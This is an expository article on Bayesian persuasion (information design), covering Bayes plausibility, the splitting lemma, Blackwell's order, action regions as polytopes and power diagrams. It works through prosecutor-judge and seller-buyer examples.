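# Bayesian persuasion with several actions and states: belief regions, Bayes plausibility and linear programs

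## What does the sender choose, and how does the receiver respond?

Bayesian persuasion is a model in game theory in which a sender influences a receiver's decision by controlling what the receiver learns. The sender cannot offer money or make threats. She chooses a rule for releasing information about a fact that matters to at least one of them, and she announces the rule before anyone knows the fact. The receiver sees what the rule produces, revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating probabilities on evidence) and then does what is best for himself. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gave the model its name and standard form.

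Bayesian persuasion is also called information design. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a survey by Kamenica (2019), compares it with mechanism design, an older branch of economics. A mechanism designer chooses the rules of a game and takes the players' information as given, whereas an information designer chooses what the players know and takes the game as given. Economists have used the model to study bank stress tests, police patrols and school grades. For instance, a school may place its students in better jobs by issuing only coarse grades than by reporting everything it knows about them.

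### The order of play

The model starts from two finite lists. One contains the states, which are the possible versions of the fact the receiver does not know. The other contains the actions open to him. The receiver's payoff function u(a, ω) gives what he gets from action a in state ω, and the sender's payoff function v(a, ω) gives what she gets. The two players share a prior, which is a probability μ₀(ω) for each state ω, and no state has prior probability zero. Recent work keeps this setup almost unchanged, as in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026). Play then runs in six steps:

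1. The sender chooses a signaling scheme, which gives the probability π(s | ω) of each signal s in each state ω.
2. The receiver learns which scheme she chose.
3. Chance determines the state, according to the prior.
4. The scheme produces a signal, with the probabilities it prescribes for that state.
5. The receiver sees the signal but not the state.
6. The receiver takes an action, and both players collect their payoffs.

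A signal can be anything at all: a grade, a laboratory result, a word. All that matters is how likely it is in each state. If every signal is equally likely in all states, the scheme tells the receiver nothing. If each state has its own signal, the scheme amounts to full disclosure. (Kamenica and Gentzkow use the word "signal" for the whole scheme and "signal realization" for what the receiver sees.)

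After signal s, the receiver's probability for state ω moves from the prior to the posterior

μ(ω | s) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′),

where the sum runs over all states ω′. He then takes the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior. Kamenica calls this behavior mechanical, and it does lack the guesswork common in other models of communication. In cheap talk, for example, an informed sender can send any message at no cost, so the listener has to ask why she sent this one. Here the sender has no decision left to make once the state is settled, and the receiver has no motive to decode.

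The only strategic choice is therefore in step 1, where the sender picks the scheme that maximizes her expected payoff, Σ μ₀(ω) π(s | ω) v(a(s), ω), summed over all states and signals, where a(s) is the receiver's response to s. The problem is awkward in this form because changing the scheme can change both how often each signal comes up and how the receiver responds to it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

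Kamenica and Gentzkow begin with the example of a criminal trial. A defendant is guilty or innocent, and a judge must convict or acquit. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order), and she must by law report the full outcome.

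With no investigation, the judge always acquits, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If an investigation always uncovers the truth, he convicts only the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation is partly informative and has two outcomes, g and i. The outcome is always g for a guilty defendant, while for an innocent one it is g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7.

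The judge convicts on g only if at least half the defendants who produce g are guilty. The guilty make up 0.3 of all defendants, so the prosecutor can add at most another 0.3 from the innocent, which is 3/7 of the innocent. Outcome g then occurs with probability 0.6, after which the judge's posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5. Outcome i occurs with probability 0.4, after which he is certain of innocence. He convicts 60 percent of defendants even though he knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

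The judge reasons correctly. He is right every time he acquits and half the time he convicts, so his expected payoff is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. He would get the same 0.7 by acquitting everyone without an investigation, so the prosecutor keeps the entire gain from the information. Full disclosure would give the judge 1.

### Commitment and ties

The prosecutor's result depends on her power to commit to a scheme. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, separate this assumption into three parts: the receiver knows exactly how the sender gathers information, the sender discloses everything she finds, and she cannot fabricate or misreport. They consider the sender's commitment power questionable in many applications, and give conditions under which she does as well without the first two parts as with all three.

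Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong but argue that it fits many real settings. American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favors the accused, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, and they have a strong incentive to disclose the rest. Leading medical journals consider a randomized trial only if its researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Schools publish grading policies and then apply them to thousands of students.

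Another worry is that the sender can choose any scheme, including full disclosure, although no real investigation is sure to find the truth. An earlier version of the paper, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2009), makes this assumption explicit for the prosecutor. The 2011 article addresses the worry by redefining the state as the finding of the best investigation available, which makes full disclosure feasible by definition. The receiver's payoffs are then averages over whatever that investigation would leave unknown.

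The other standing assumption in Kamenica and Gentzkow is that an indifferent receiver takes the action the sender prefers. The judge is indifferent at a posterior of exactly 0.5. If he acquitted there, the prosecutor could send slightly fewer innocent defendants to outcome g, raise the posterior a little above 0.5, and win convictions just under 60 percent of the time. Any such scheme could be improved slightly, so no best scheme would exist. Breaking ties in the sender's favor avoids this problem and is nearly harmless, provided that she knows the receiver's payoffs exactly.

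### Where the model came from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion is older than its name. In the 1960s the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired a group of game theorists that included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. According to Kamenica, one worry was that American negotiating strategy might reveal facts about the American arsenal. Aumann and Maschler studied two players who repeatedly play the same zero-sum game, where only one of them knows which game it is. The other learns from the informed player's moves. The reports became widely available only in 1995, in the book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

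Renault (2018), in the encyclopedia entry *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains that the informed player cannot use his information without revealing it. Since only long-run average payoffs count, his early moves do not lower his payoff and work as signals. Deciding how much to reveal leads to the same optimization problem that the prosecutor faces.

Researchers disagree about how close the two models are. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe them as mathematically analogous, in part because Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) implicitly allows for commitment. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, rejects that reason. The informed player in the repeated game knows the state and chooses his own moves, so nothing binds him to a random rule fixed beforehand. She adds that the hard part of Aumann and Maschler's result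 has no counterpart in persuasion, since they also had to prove that the uninformed player can limit his opponent to the payoff from optimal signaling. Her objection seems right about the strategic situation, but it doesn't affect the shared mathematics.

The closest economic forerunner is Brocas and Carrillo's *Influence through ignorance* (2007). Their working paper, *A Theory of Influence* (2005), has two states, A and B, and three actions, a, o and b. The leader prefers a to o and o to b in either state. The decision-maker takes a when A is likely enough, b when B is likely enough, and o in between. Information comes from repeated public draws from one fixed, imperfect test, and the leader controls only when to stop. For example, a committee chairman can end the discussion and call a vote while opinion favors him.

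Rayo and Segal (2010), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, let the sender choose any disclosure rule in a more specialized setting. Their sender has prospects that vary in profit to her and in relevance to the receiver, and she typically does best by pooling less relevant, more profitable prospects with more relevant, less profitable ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow allowed any payoffs for both players and any scheme for the sender.

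### What two states conceal

With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of guilt. The judge's threshold divides this range at one point, the belief at which he is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. To get a conviction in the best way, the prosecutor need only bring the judge to that belief. Brocas and Carrillo's third action adds a second threshold, which divides the range into three intervals.

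With three states a belief is a list of three nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. The set of all such lists, the belief simplex, is a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. A few terms describe what goes on inside it:

- A convex combination of some points is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The convex combinations of two points fill the segment between them.
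- A set is convex if it contains every convex combination of its points.
- An extreme point of a convex set is a point that is not a convex combination of other points in the set.
- A polytope is a bounded set that finitely many linear inequalities define, such as a triangle or a cube. Its extreme points are its corners.

The receiver's expected payoff from an action is a sum of payoffs multiplied by probabilities, so it is linear in his belief. He therefore prefers one action to another when his belief satisfies a linear inequality. With two states, he is indifferent between two actions at a single point on the segment of beliefs. With three states, he is indifferent along a line in the triangle, and a sender who makes him indifferent must choose which belief on that line to induce. She may also have to weigh one favorable action against another, a choice that never arises with only two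 actions.

Examples with two actions can also mislead about efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other pattern of actions across states would make one player better off without hurting the other. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 result by Ichihashi that persuasion with two actions always ends efficiently. It shows that persuasion with more than two actions can end inefficiently. In problems with one safe action and several risky ones, this happens for broad sets of priors and receiver preferences.

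The sender's payoff is easy to plot as a function of beliefs only when there are two or three states. With more states, the analysis relies on algebra, mostly linear programs. A linear program is the problem of maximizing a linear expression subject to finitely many linear equations and inequalities. When the points that satisfy the constraints form a polytope, at least one of its corners is a solution.

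### A seller and a buyer

The smallest problem with all of these features has three states and three actions. A seller offers two products to a buyer who does not know whether either suits him. Neither does in state 0, product 1 does in state 1, and product 2 does in state 2. The buyer gets 1 from buying a suitable product, −2 from buying an unsuitable one, and 0 from buying nothing. The seller earns 1 on product 1 and 2 on product 2, regardless of the state. Each cell below gives the buyer's payoff and then the seller's.

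| State | Prior | Buy product 1 | Buy product 2 | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neither suits) | 0.6 | −2, 1 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 1 (product 1 suits) | 0.2 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 2 (product 2 suits) | 0.2 | −2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let pᵢ be the buyer's probability for state i. His expected payoff from buying product i is pᵢ − 2(1 − pᵢ) = 3pᵢ − 2, which is at least zero exactly when pᵢ ≥ 2/3. This threshold depends on the ratio of loss to gain. In Arieli and Stewart's two-state example, the loss from a bad purchase is 3 instead of 2, so the threshold is 3/4. Two probabilities cannot both reach 2/3, so the buyer never wants to buy both products. He buys product 1 if p₁ ≥ 2/3, product 2 if p₂ ≥ 2/3, and nothing otherwise. At exactly 2/3 he is indifferent, and he buys under the tie-breaking assumption.

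Under the prior (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), either purchase gives the buyer an expected payoff of −1.4, so a seller who discloses nothing earns 0. With full disclosure, she sells each product with probability 0.2 and earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6.

She can improve on that with the prosecutor's trick, disclosing states 1 and 2 truthfully but sending the signal for product 2 with probability 1/6 in state 0. That signal now occurs with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3, and a buyer who sees it has the posterior (1/3, 0, 2/3), which is just enough for him to buy. The seller's expected payoff rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, while the buyer's falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The buyer's posterior is (1, 0, 0) with probability 0.5, (0, 1, 0) with probability 0.2, and (1/3, 0, 2/3) with probability 0.3.

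## Which distributions of beliefs can a signaling scheme produce?

Weighted by their probabilities, the buyer's three possible posteriors under the seller's last scheme average to 0.5 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6 for state 0, 0.2 for state 1 and 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 for state 2, which is the prior. The posteriors average to the prior under every signaling scheme. Conversely, any set of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some scheme, so the seller can choose the posteriors first and work out the scheme afterwards.

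### The averaging condition

A distribution of posteriors τ consists of finitely many beliefs and a probability τ(μ) for each belief μ. Kamenica and Gentzkow call τ Bayes plausible if its average equals the prior:

Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀,

where the sum runs over the beliefs in τ. Since a belief is a list of probabilities, this is one equation for each state. They prove that some scheme produces τ if and only if τ is Bayes plausible.

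To see that every scheme passes the test, take any scheme and merge signals that lead to the same posterior. Write μ_s for the posterior after signal s, so that τ(μ_s) is the overall probability of s. There are two ways to compute the probability that the state is ω and the signal is s, and they must agree:

τ(μ_s) μ_s(ω) = μ₀(ω) π(s | ω).

This is Bayes' rule with the denominator multiplied out. Summing both sides over all signals gives the average posterior probability of ω on the left and μ₀(ω) on the right, because the probabilities π(s | ω) sum to 1 in each state. The intuition, given in Liang's lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), is that anyone who expects new information to change his mind in a particular direction should have changed it already.

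For the converse, start from a Bayes plausible τ, assign a signal s to each of its beliefs μ_s, and solve the same equation for the scheme:

π(s | ω) = μ_s(ω) τ(μ_s) / μ₀(ω).

We can divide by μ₀(ω) because no state has prior probability zero. The resulting numbers are nonnegative, and in each state they sum to 1 because Bayes plausibility makes the numerators add up to μ₀(ω), so π is a signaling scheme. Signal s has overall probability Σ_ω μ₀(ω) π(s | ω) = τ(μ_s) Σ_ω μ_s(ω) = τ(μ_s), because the entries of a belief sum to 1. The receiver's posterior after s is then μ_s(ω) τ(μ_s) / τ(μ_s) = μ_s(ω), as intended. In the web appendix to their article, Kamenica and Gentzkow extend the result to some infinite sets of states, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1.

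The receiver's response depends only on his posterior, so each posterior gives the sender a fixed expected payoff. Her value function maps each posterior to this payoff. The result reduces her problem to finding the Bayes plausible τ that maximizes the average of this function.

Game theorists know the converse as the splitting lemma. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, credits it to Aumann and Maschler and dates it to 1965. They used it for the informed player in their zero-sum games. Suppose he can guarantee himself f(q) whenever his opponent's belief is q, and the prior is an average of several beliefs. He can draw a signal from the scheme in the formula and play the strategy that guarantees f(q) at the belief q the signal would produce. This guarantees him the average of f over those beliefs, even if his opponent sees the signal.

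A special case appeared even earlier, in David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). An experiment is a signaling scheme without a strategic sender. Blackwell represented each experiment by a probability distribution over the belief simplex with mean (1/N, …, 1/N), where N is the number of states. This is Bayes plausibility for a prior that makes all states equally likely.

### A split in the triangle

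The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their convex combinations. For three points not on a line, it is the triangle with those points as corners. *Bayes plausibility* therefore implies that a sender can induce a given set of posteriors, and no others, only if the prior lies in their convex hull. *Bias Detection Via Signaling* (2024) states the splitting lemma in this geometric form, with the signal probabilities as the weights that produce the prior.

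In the buyer example, consider the posteriors (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3). The first is the corner for state 0. The others lie on the two edges that leave this corner, each two thirds of the way along, where the buyer is just willing to buy product 1 or product 2. Their convex hull contains every belief that gives state 0 a probability of at least 1/3, so it contains the prior:

(0.6, 0.2, 0.2) = 0.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (1/3, 2/3, 0) + 0.3 × (1/3, 0, 2/3).

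The three posteriors are affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights. For three points in a triangle, this means that they are not all on one line. So 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are the only weights that average the posteriors to the prior.

The formula now gives the scheme. In state 0, the signal for buying nothing has probability 1 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3, and the signal for each product has probability (1/3 × 0.3) / 0.6 = 1/6. In state 1, the signal for product 1 has probability (2/3 × 0.3) / 0.2 = 1. In state 2, the signal for product 2 also has probability 1, by the same calculation.

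| State | Signal "nothing" | Signal "product 1" | Signal "product 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overall probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The seller earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, up from 0.8, and she cannot earn more than 0.9. The buyer is indifferent whenever he buys, so his expected payoff is 0.

She cannot drop the signal "nothing" and split the buyer's beliefs evenly between (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), although he would then always buy and she would earn 1.5. These two beliefs average to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) rather than the prior. Other weights would not help, because both beliefs give state 0 a probability of 1/3 and the prior gives it 0.6. If we apply the formula anyway, it assigns the signal for product 1 a "probability" of (2/3 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 5/3 in state 1, and the signal probabilities in state 0 add up to only 5/9.

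A distribution can also fail because its weights are wrong, even when other weights on the same posteriors would work. With weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the three posteriors in the table's scheme average to (7/15, 4/15, 4/15), which is not the prior.

### How often can the sender induce a given belief?

A sender can induce any belief with positive probability, but Bayes' rule limits how high that probability can be. When s is the signal that induces μ, τ(μ) μ(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω), which is at most μ₀(ω) because π(s | ω) is at most 1. The highest probability with which she can induce μ is therefore the smallest ratio μ₀(ω)/μ(ω) over the states that μ gives positive probability. For (1/3, 0, 2/3) the ratios are 1.8 and 0.3, so the seller can bring the buyer to this belief at most 30 percent of the time.

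The same limit explains the prosecutor's conviction rate. The posteriors must average 0.3, so a posterior of 0.5 or more can occur at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent of the time.

So the sender can move the receiver's belief in any direction some of the time, provided that other signals move it back and the average stays at the prior. If her payoff were linear in the receiver's posterior, these movements would cancel and no scheme would do better than revealing nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow trace the prosecutor's gain to a nonlinear response, in which the judge's action jumps at a threshold instead of changing in proportion to his belief. A signal that lowers the judge's belief in guilt doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge would have acquitted anyway.

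The posterior probabilities of each state must average to that state's prior probability. With three or more states, it is not enough for the average of a summary, such as the expected value of the state, to match its prior value. When several receivers each see a private signal, this condition does not determine which beliefs they can hold jointly.

### More and less informative schemes

Disclosing nothing leaves the receiver's belief at the prior with certainty. Full disclosure moves his belief to a corner of the belief simplex, reaching each corner with the prior probability of the corresponding state. Every other scheme lies between these two in Blackwell's order.

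Scheme B is a garbling of scheme A if someone who saw only A's signal could produce B's signal by adding random noise, without knowing the state. Every scheme is a garbling of full disclosure. A distribution of posteriors is a mean-preserving spread of another if one can get it by splitting each belief in the other into several beliefs with the same average. The Bayes plausible distributions are thus the mean-preserving spreads of the prior. Blackwell's theorem, which Liang proves for finitely many states, makes three statements equivalent:

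- B is a garbling of A.
- A is worth at least as much as B to every decision-maker, whatever his prior and payoffs.
- For every prior, A's distribution of posteriors is a mean-preserving spread of B's.

Splitting a belief into several that average to it cannot hurt the decision-maker. At any belief, his best expected payoff is the largest of several linear functions, one for each action. Such a function is convex, so its value at an average of beliefs is at most the average of its values at those beliefs. It is harder to prove that if A is worth at least as much as B in every decision problem, then some garbling of A reproduces B. If no garbling does, a separating-hyperplane argument (which draws a plane between a convex set and a point outside it) yields a decision problem in which B is worth more.

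In 1951 Blackwell showed that garbling is equivalent to a spread of posteriors for any finite number of states, but he could prove only for two states that both are equivalent to a ranking by value. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and gives a new proof without that restriction. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) generalizes the theorem by studying which other orders on distributions of posteriors can be described both by usefulness in decisions and by the addition of noise.

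The seller's schemes illustrate the order. She can get the scheme in the table from the earlier one, which disclosed state 1 truthfully and earned her 0.8, by switching the signal for buying nothing to the signal for product 1 with probability 1/5. The signal for buying nothing has probability 0.5, so this moves probability 0.1 to the signal for product 1, whose posterior becomes (1/3, 2/3, 0). The scheme in the table is therefore a garbling of the earlier scheme, which is a garbling of full disclosure.

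| Scheme, from least to most informative | Buyer's expected payoff | Seller's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 |
| Split into (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0), (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Split into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Full disclosure | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The buyer's payoff never falls as the schemes become more informative, as the theorem requires. The seller's payoff rises and then falls. The theorem does not restrict her payoff, because she does not make the decision.

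Many pairs of schemes cannot be ranked. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) gives a geometric test. If the posteriors of scheme A are affinely independent, scheme B is a garbling of A exactly when all of B's posteriors lie in the convex hull of A's. Suppose the seller changes the earlier scheme by disclosing state 2 truthfully and sending the signal for product 1 with probability 1/6 in state 0. The posteriors are now (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The last lies outside the triangle of the earlier scheme's posteriors, and the earlier scheme's (0, 1, 0) lies outside the new triangle, so neither scheme is a garbling of the other. This buyer gets 0.2 from both, but among buyers with other payoffs, some would prefer the earlier scheme and others the new one.

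### When the priors differ

The averaging condition uses the prior both as the receiver's starting belief and to determine how often the sender expects each signal. If the players have different priors, the receiver's prior plays the first role and the sender's plays the second. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, assume that both players consider every state possible and agree on how likely each signal is in each state. Each player's posteriors still average to that player's prior when weighted by the signal probabilities that player expects. However, the receiver's posteriors need not average to his prior when weighted by the probabilities the sender expects.

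In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. His effort equals the benefit he expects. His prior is (0.10, 0.40, 0.50), so without more information his effort is 1.7. The politician is more pessimistic, with prior (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) and an expected benefit of 1.1. She therefore expects full disclosure to lower his effort to 1.1 on average. Instead, she chooses a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if not, it rises to about 1.83. She thinks the second outcome has probability 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. With a common prior she could not gain, because her payoff is linear in his belief.

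This freedom has limits. Alonso and Câmara show that the sender's posterior determines the receiver's. To get his probabilities from hers, one multiplies her probability for each state by the ratio of his prior to hers, then rescales so that the results sum to 1. This rule is the same for every scheme, so disagreement changes how often she expects each movement in his beliefs, but not which movements are possible. Even so, she can gain under almost every pair of priors if there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals his expectation of the state, and her payoff varies smoothly with that action and always responds to it. The gain is by her own estimate, and Alonso and Câmara take no position on whose prior is correct. The bureaucrat, who gives the favorable outcome probability 0.6, expects his effort to average 1.7 with or without the test.

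## What shape is the set of beliefs at which an action is best?

To choose among Bayes plausible distributions, the sender has to know what the receiver does at each belief. The receiver's best choices divide the belief simplex into regions, one for each action. With finitely many states and actions, every region is a polytope.

### One inequality for each rival action

Write q for a belief and q(ω) for the probability it gives to state ω. At q the receiver likes action a at least as much as action b if

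Σ q(ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states. With three states, the beliefs that satisfy this linear inequality lie on one side of the line of indifference. With more states a plane or its higher-dimensional analogue (a hyperplane) replaces the line, and the set on one side of it is a half-space.

Action a is a best choice at q if it passes this test against every rival. Its action region C_a is therefore the intersection of the belief simplex with these half-spaces, one for each rival b. The simplex and the half-spaces are all convex, so C_a is convex. It is also a polytope, because the simplex is a polytope and there are finitely many half-spaces.

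The regions cover the whole simplex, because at every belief at least one of the finitely many actions is best. Two regions C_a and C_b overlap only at beliefs where the receiver is indifferent between a and b. These beliefs satisfy the inequality above with equality, so they lie on a single line or hyperplane unless the two actions give the same payoff in every state, in which case we can treat them as one action.

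Some of the inequalities may be redundant. The buyer's threshold for product 1, p₁ ≥ 2/3, implies p₁ ≥ p₂, the condition for preferring product 1 to product 2. The region for buying nothing needs both of its inequalities, p₁ ≤ 2/3 and p₂ ≤ 2/3.

The prior does not appear in these inequalities, so the regions do not depend on it. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, use a version that contains the prior, because their sender does not know it and so cannot compute posteriors. They describe a signal s by its probabilities π(s | ω) and test whether Σ π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0. This is the same inequality after writing q using Bayes' rule and multiplying both sides by the positive denominator.

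### The highest of several planes

The regions can also be described starting from the receiver's payoffs. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) represents an action as a list of payoffs, one for each state. With three states, the beliefs form a triangle, and each action's expected payoff is a plane over that triangle, with its height at each corner equal to the action's payoff in that state.

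The receiver picks the highest sheet at each belief, so his best expected payoff is

U(q) = max over a of Σ q(ω) u(a, ω),

the upper envelope of the sheets. Its graph is a convex surface made of flat facets. The facet of action a lies over exactly those beliefs at which a is best, so C_a is the shadow that the facet casts straight down onto the simplex. In the buyer example, the surface has a floor at height 0, where he buys nothing. From it two facets rise to height 1, over certainty of state 1 and certainty of state 2.

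The envelope is linear within each region, so information that never moves the receiver's belief out of one region has no value to him. A new action adds a sheet, and the beliefs where that sheet lies above the old envelope move from the old regions to the new action's region.

*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) uses the example of a doctor treating an injured hand to show how a new action changes these regions. The hand may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture, and at first the doctor can only apply a cast or do nothing. Surgery, which is best only when a displaced fracture is very likely, takes its beliefs from one old region. Exercises, which are better than doing nothing for a fracture but worse for a sprain, take a band from the middle and so cut into both old regions. Information that moves beliefs only within that band could change the doctor's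 choice before, but no longer does. Whitmeyer proves that adding an action that is strictly best at some beliefs makes all information at least as valuable as before, whatever the prior, exactly when the new action's region lies inside one old region.

### Power diagrams

In geometry, divisions of this kind are called power diagrams. A power diagram is defined by a list of points, called sites, each with a number called its weight. The cell of a site contains every point x whose squared distance to that site, minus the site's weight, is no larger than the same quantity for any other site. If all the weights are equal, each point belongs to the cell of its nearest site. Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues (2025), in *The Extreme Points of Fusions*, mention crystal growth and animal territories as examples of where such patterns occur.

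One line of algebra connects sites to actions. The squared distance from x to a site s is |x|² − 2x·s + |s|², where x·s is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The term |x|² is the same for every site, so the cell of s is where

2x·s − |s|² + w

is highest, with w the weight of s. This expression is linear in x apart from a constant, so the cells are the shadows of an upper envelope. Conversely, an action whose expected payoff is k·x + c has the site k/2 and the weight c + |k|²/4.

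For the buyer, take (p₁, p₂) as the coordinates of a belief. Buying nothing gives a payoff of 0, and the two products give 3p₁ − 2 and 3p₂ − 2. Buying nothing has the site (0, 0) and weight 0, and the products have the sites (3/2, 0) and (0, 3/2) with weight 1/4 each. At the belief (2/3, 0), the squared distance to (3/2, 0) minus the weight is 25/36 − 1/4 = 4/9. The squared distance to (0, 0) is also 4/9, so the buyer is indifferent between buying nothing and buying the first product, which agrees with their payoffs of 0 there. The border between two cells is perpendicular to the line through their sites, so the border between these two lies on the line p₁ = 2/3. The sites of both products lie outside the triangle of beliefs, which doesn't affect the construction.

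A polyhedral division of the simplex cuts it into polytopes, any two of which either share a complete face, such as a corner or an edge, or do not touch. The division is regular if some convex function is linear on each piece and on no larger set. Kleiner and colleagues credit Aurenhammer (1987) with the general theorem that power diagrams are exactly the regular polyhedral divisions.

Every regular division also comes from some receiver. The convex function has a linear formula on each piece, and this formula extends to the whole simplex. Its value at each corner is the receiver's payoff, in that corner's state, from the action for that piece.

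Many receivers with different payoffs have the same regions. Only payoff differences enter the inequalities, so adding a bonus that depends on the state but not on the action leaves the regions unchanged. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number also leaves them unchanged. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, states that the regions determine the envelope up to these two changes. That claim is too strong when some regions do not touch. For example, if product 1 paid the buyer 2 or −4 instead of 1 or −2, and product 2's payoffs stayed the same, his threshold for each product would still be 2/3 and no region would move. Whitmeyer's main results still hold because he fixes the scale separately for neighboring regions.

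Green and Osband (1991), in *A Revealed Preference Theory for Expected Utility*, start from a similar problem, in which an observer sees a person's choices from a fixed set of actions as the probabilities change. Whitmeyer's observer sees only how the person ranks sources of information, but finitely many such comparisons are enough to recover the regions. For example, the person is indifferent between keeping a belief at the average of a region's corners and learning which corner his belief moves to only if the envelope is linear across the region.

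### Convex pieces that no payoffs produce

With two states, any division of the segment of beliefs into intervals is regular, because some convex function bends exactly at the points where the intervals meet. With three states, a division into convex pieces may not be regular.

Suppose that piece A contains the beliefs with p₀ ≥ 1/2, and that the line p₁ = p₂ cuts the rest of the triangle into B and C. All three pieces are convex. If they were action regions, the receiver would be indifferent between A and B on half of the line p₀ = 1/2 and between A and C on the other half. A payoff difference that is zero on part of a line is zero on all of it, so he would be indifferent between B and C along the whole line p₀ = 1/2. But the border between B and C lies on p₁ = p₂, so the three pieces cannot be action regions.

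Nested cuts like this one also appear in *Bins* (Whitmeyer, 2026), which studies how to compress a source of information into at most k messages. A summary is undominated if no other summary with at most k messages is at least as good in every decision problem and better in some. Under a regularity condition on the source, a summary is undominated exactly when it uses all k messages and comes from a power diagram whose cells may be subdivided by further power diagrams. For one fixed decision problem with at least k actions worth distinguishing, every optimal summary comes from an ordinary power diagram.

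A pinwheel is harder to rule out, since its pieces fit together along whole edges. Write e₀, e₁ and e₂ for the corners of the belief triangle, and take three beliefs inside it:

- x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)
- y = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)
- z = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5)

The segments e₀x, e₁y and e₂z and the sides of the small triangle xyz divide the triangle e₀e₁e₂ into four convex pieces, which are the small triangle and three quadrilaterals around it. Piece a is the quadrilateral on the side e₀e₁, piece b is the one on e₁e₂ and piece c is the one on e₂e₀.

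Suppose that these pieces are action regions. Pieces a and b meet along the segment from e₁ to y, where 2p₂ = 3p₀, so the receiver is indifferent between a and b on the whole of that line. Similarly, he is indifferent between c and a where 2p₁ = 3p₂, and between b and c only where 2p₀ = 3p₁. The first two lines cross at (4/19, 9/19, 6/19), so he must be indifferent among all three actions there. But 2p₀ is 8/19 at that belief and 3p₁ is 27/19, so he cannot be indifferent between b and c. No payoffs can therefore produce the pinwheel, whatever the action for the middle piece, because the argument compares only a, b and c.

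The twist causes the problem. If we move x, y and z to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), the three lines meet at the center of the triangle, and we can find payoffs that produce this division. The middle action gives the receiver −3/4 in every state. Each outer action gives him −3 in the state whose corner its piece does not touch, and 0 in the other two.

### Actions that are never best, or barely

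Some actions are not best at any belief, so their region is empty. Suppose the seller adds a rental of product 2 that gives the buyer a payoff of 0.5 if the product suits him (state 2) and −1.1 if it does not. The rental is better than buying nothing in state 2 and better than buying product 2 in the other states, but the buyer never chooses it. A fair coin toss between buying product 2 and buying nothing would give him an expected payoff of 0.5 in state 2 and −1 in the other two states, so the toss is never worse than the rental and is better in two states. At any belief, either buying product 2 or buying nothing is at least as good as the toss. The sender can delete such an action from the problem.

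If an unsuitable rental costs exactly 1, the expected payoff from renting is half that from buying, which is 3p₂ − 2. The buyer prefers to buy when 3p₂ − 2 is positive and to do nothing when it is negative. Renting is a best choice only when p₂ = 2/3, so its region is a segment with no area. If an unsuitable rental costs 2 in state 1 but still 1 in the other unsuitable state, the region shrinks to the single belief (1/3, 0, 2/3).

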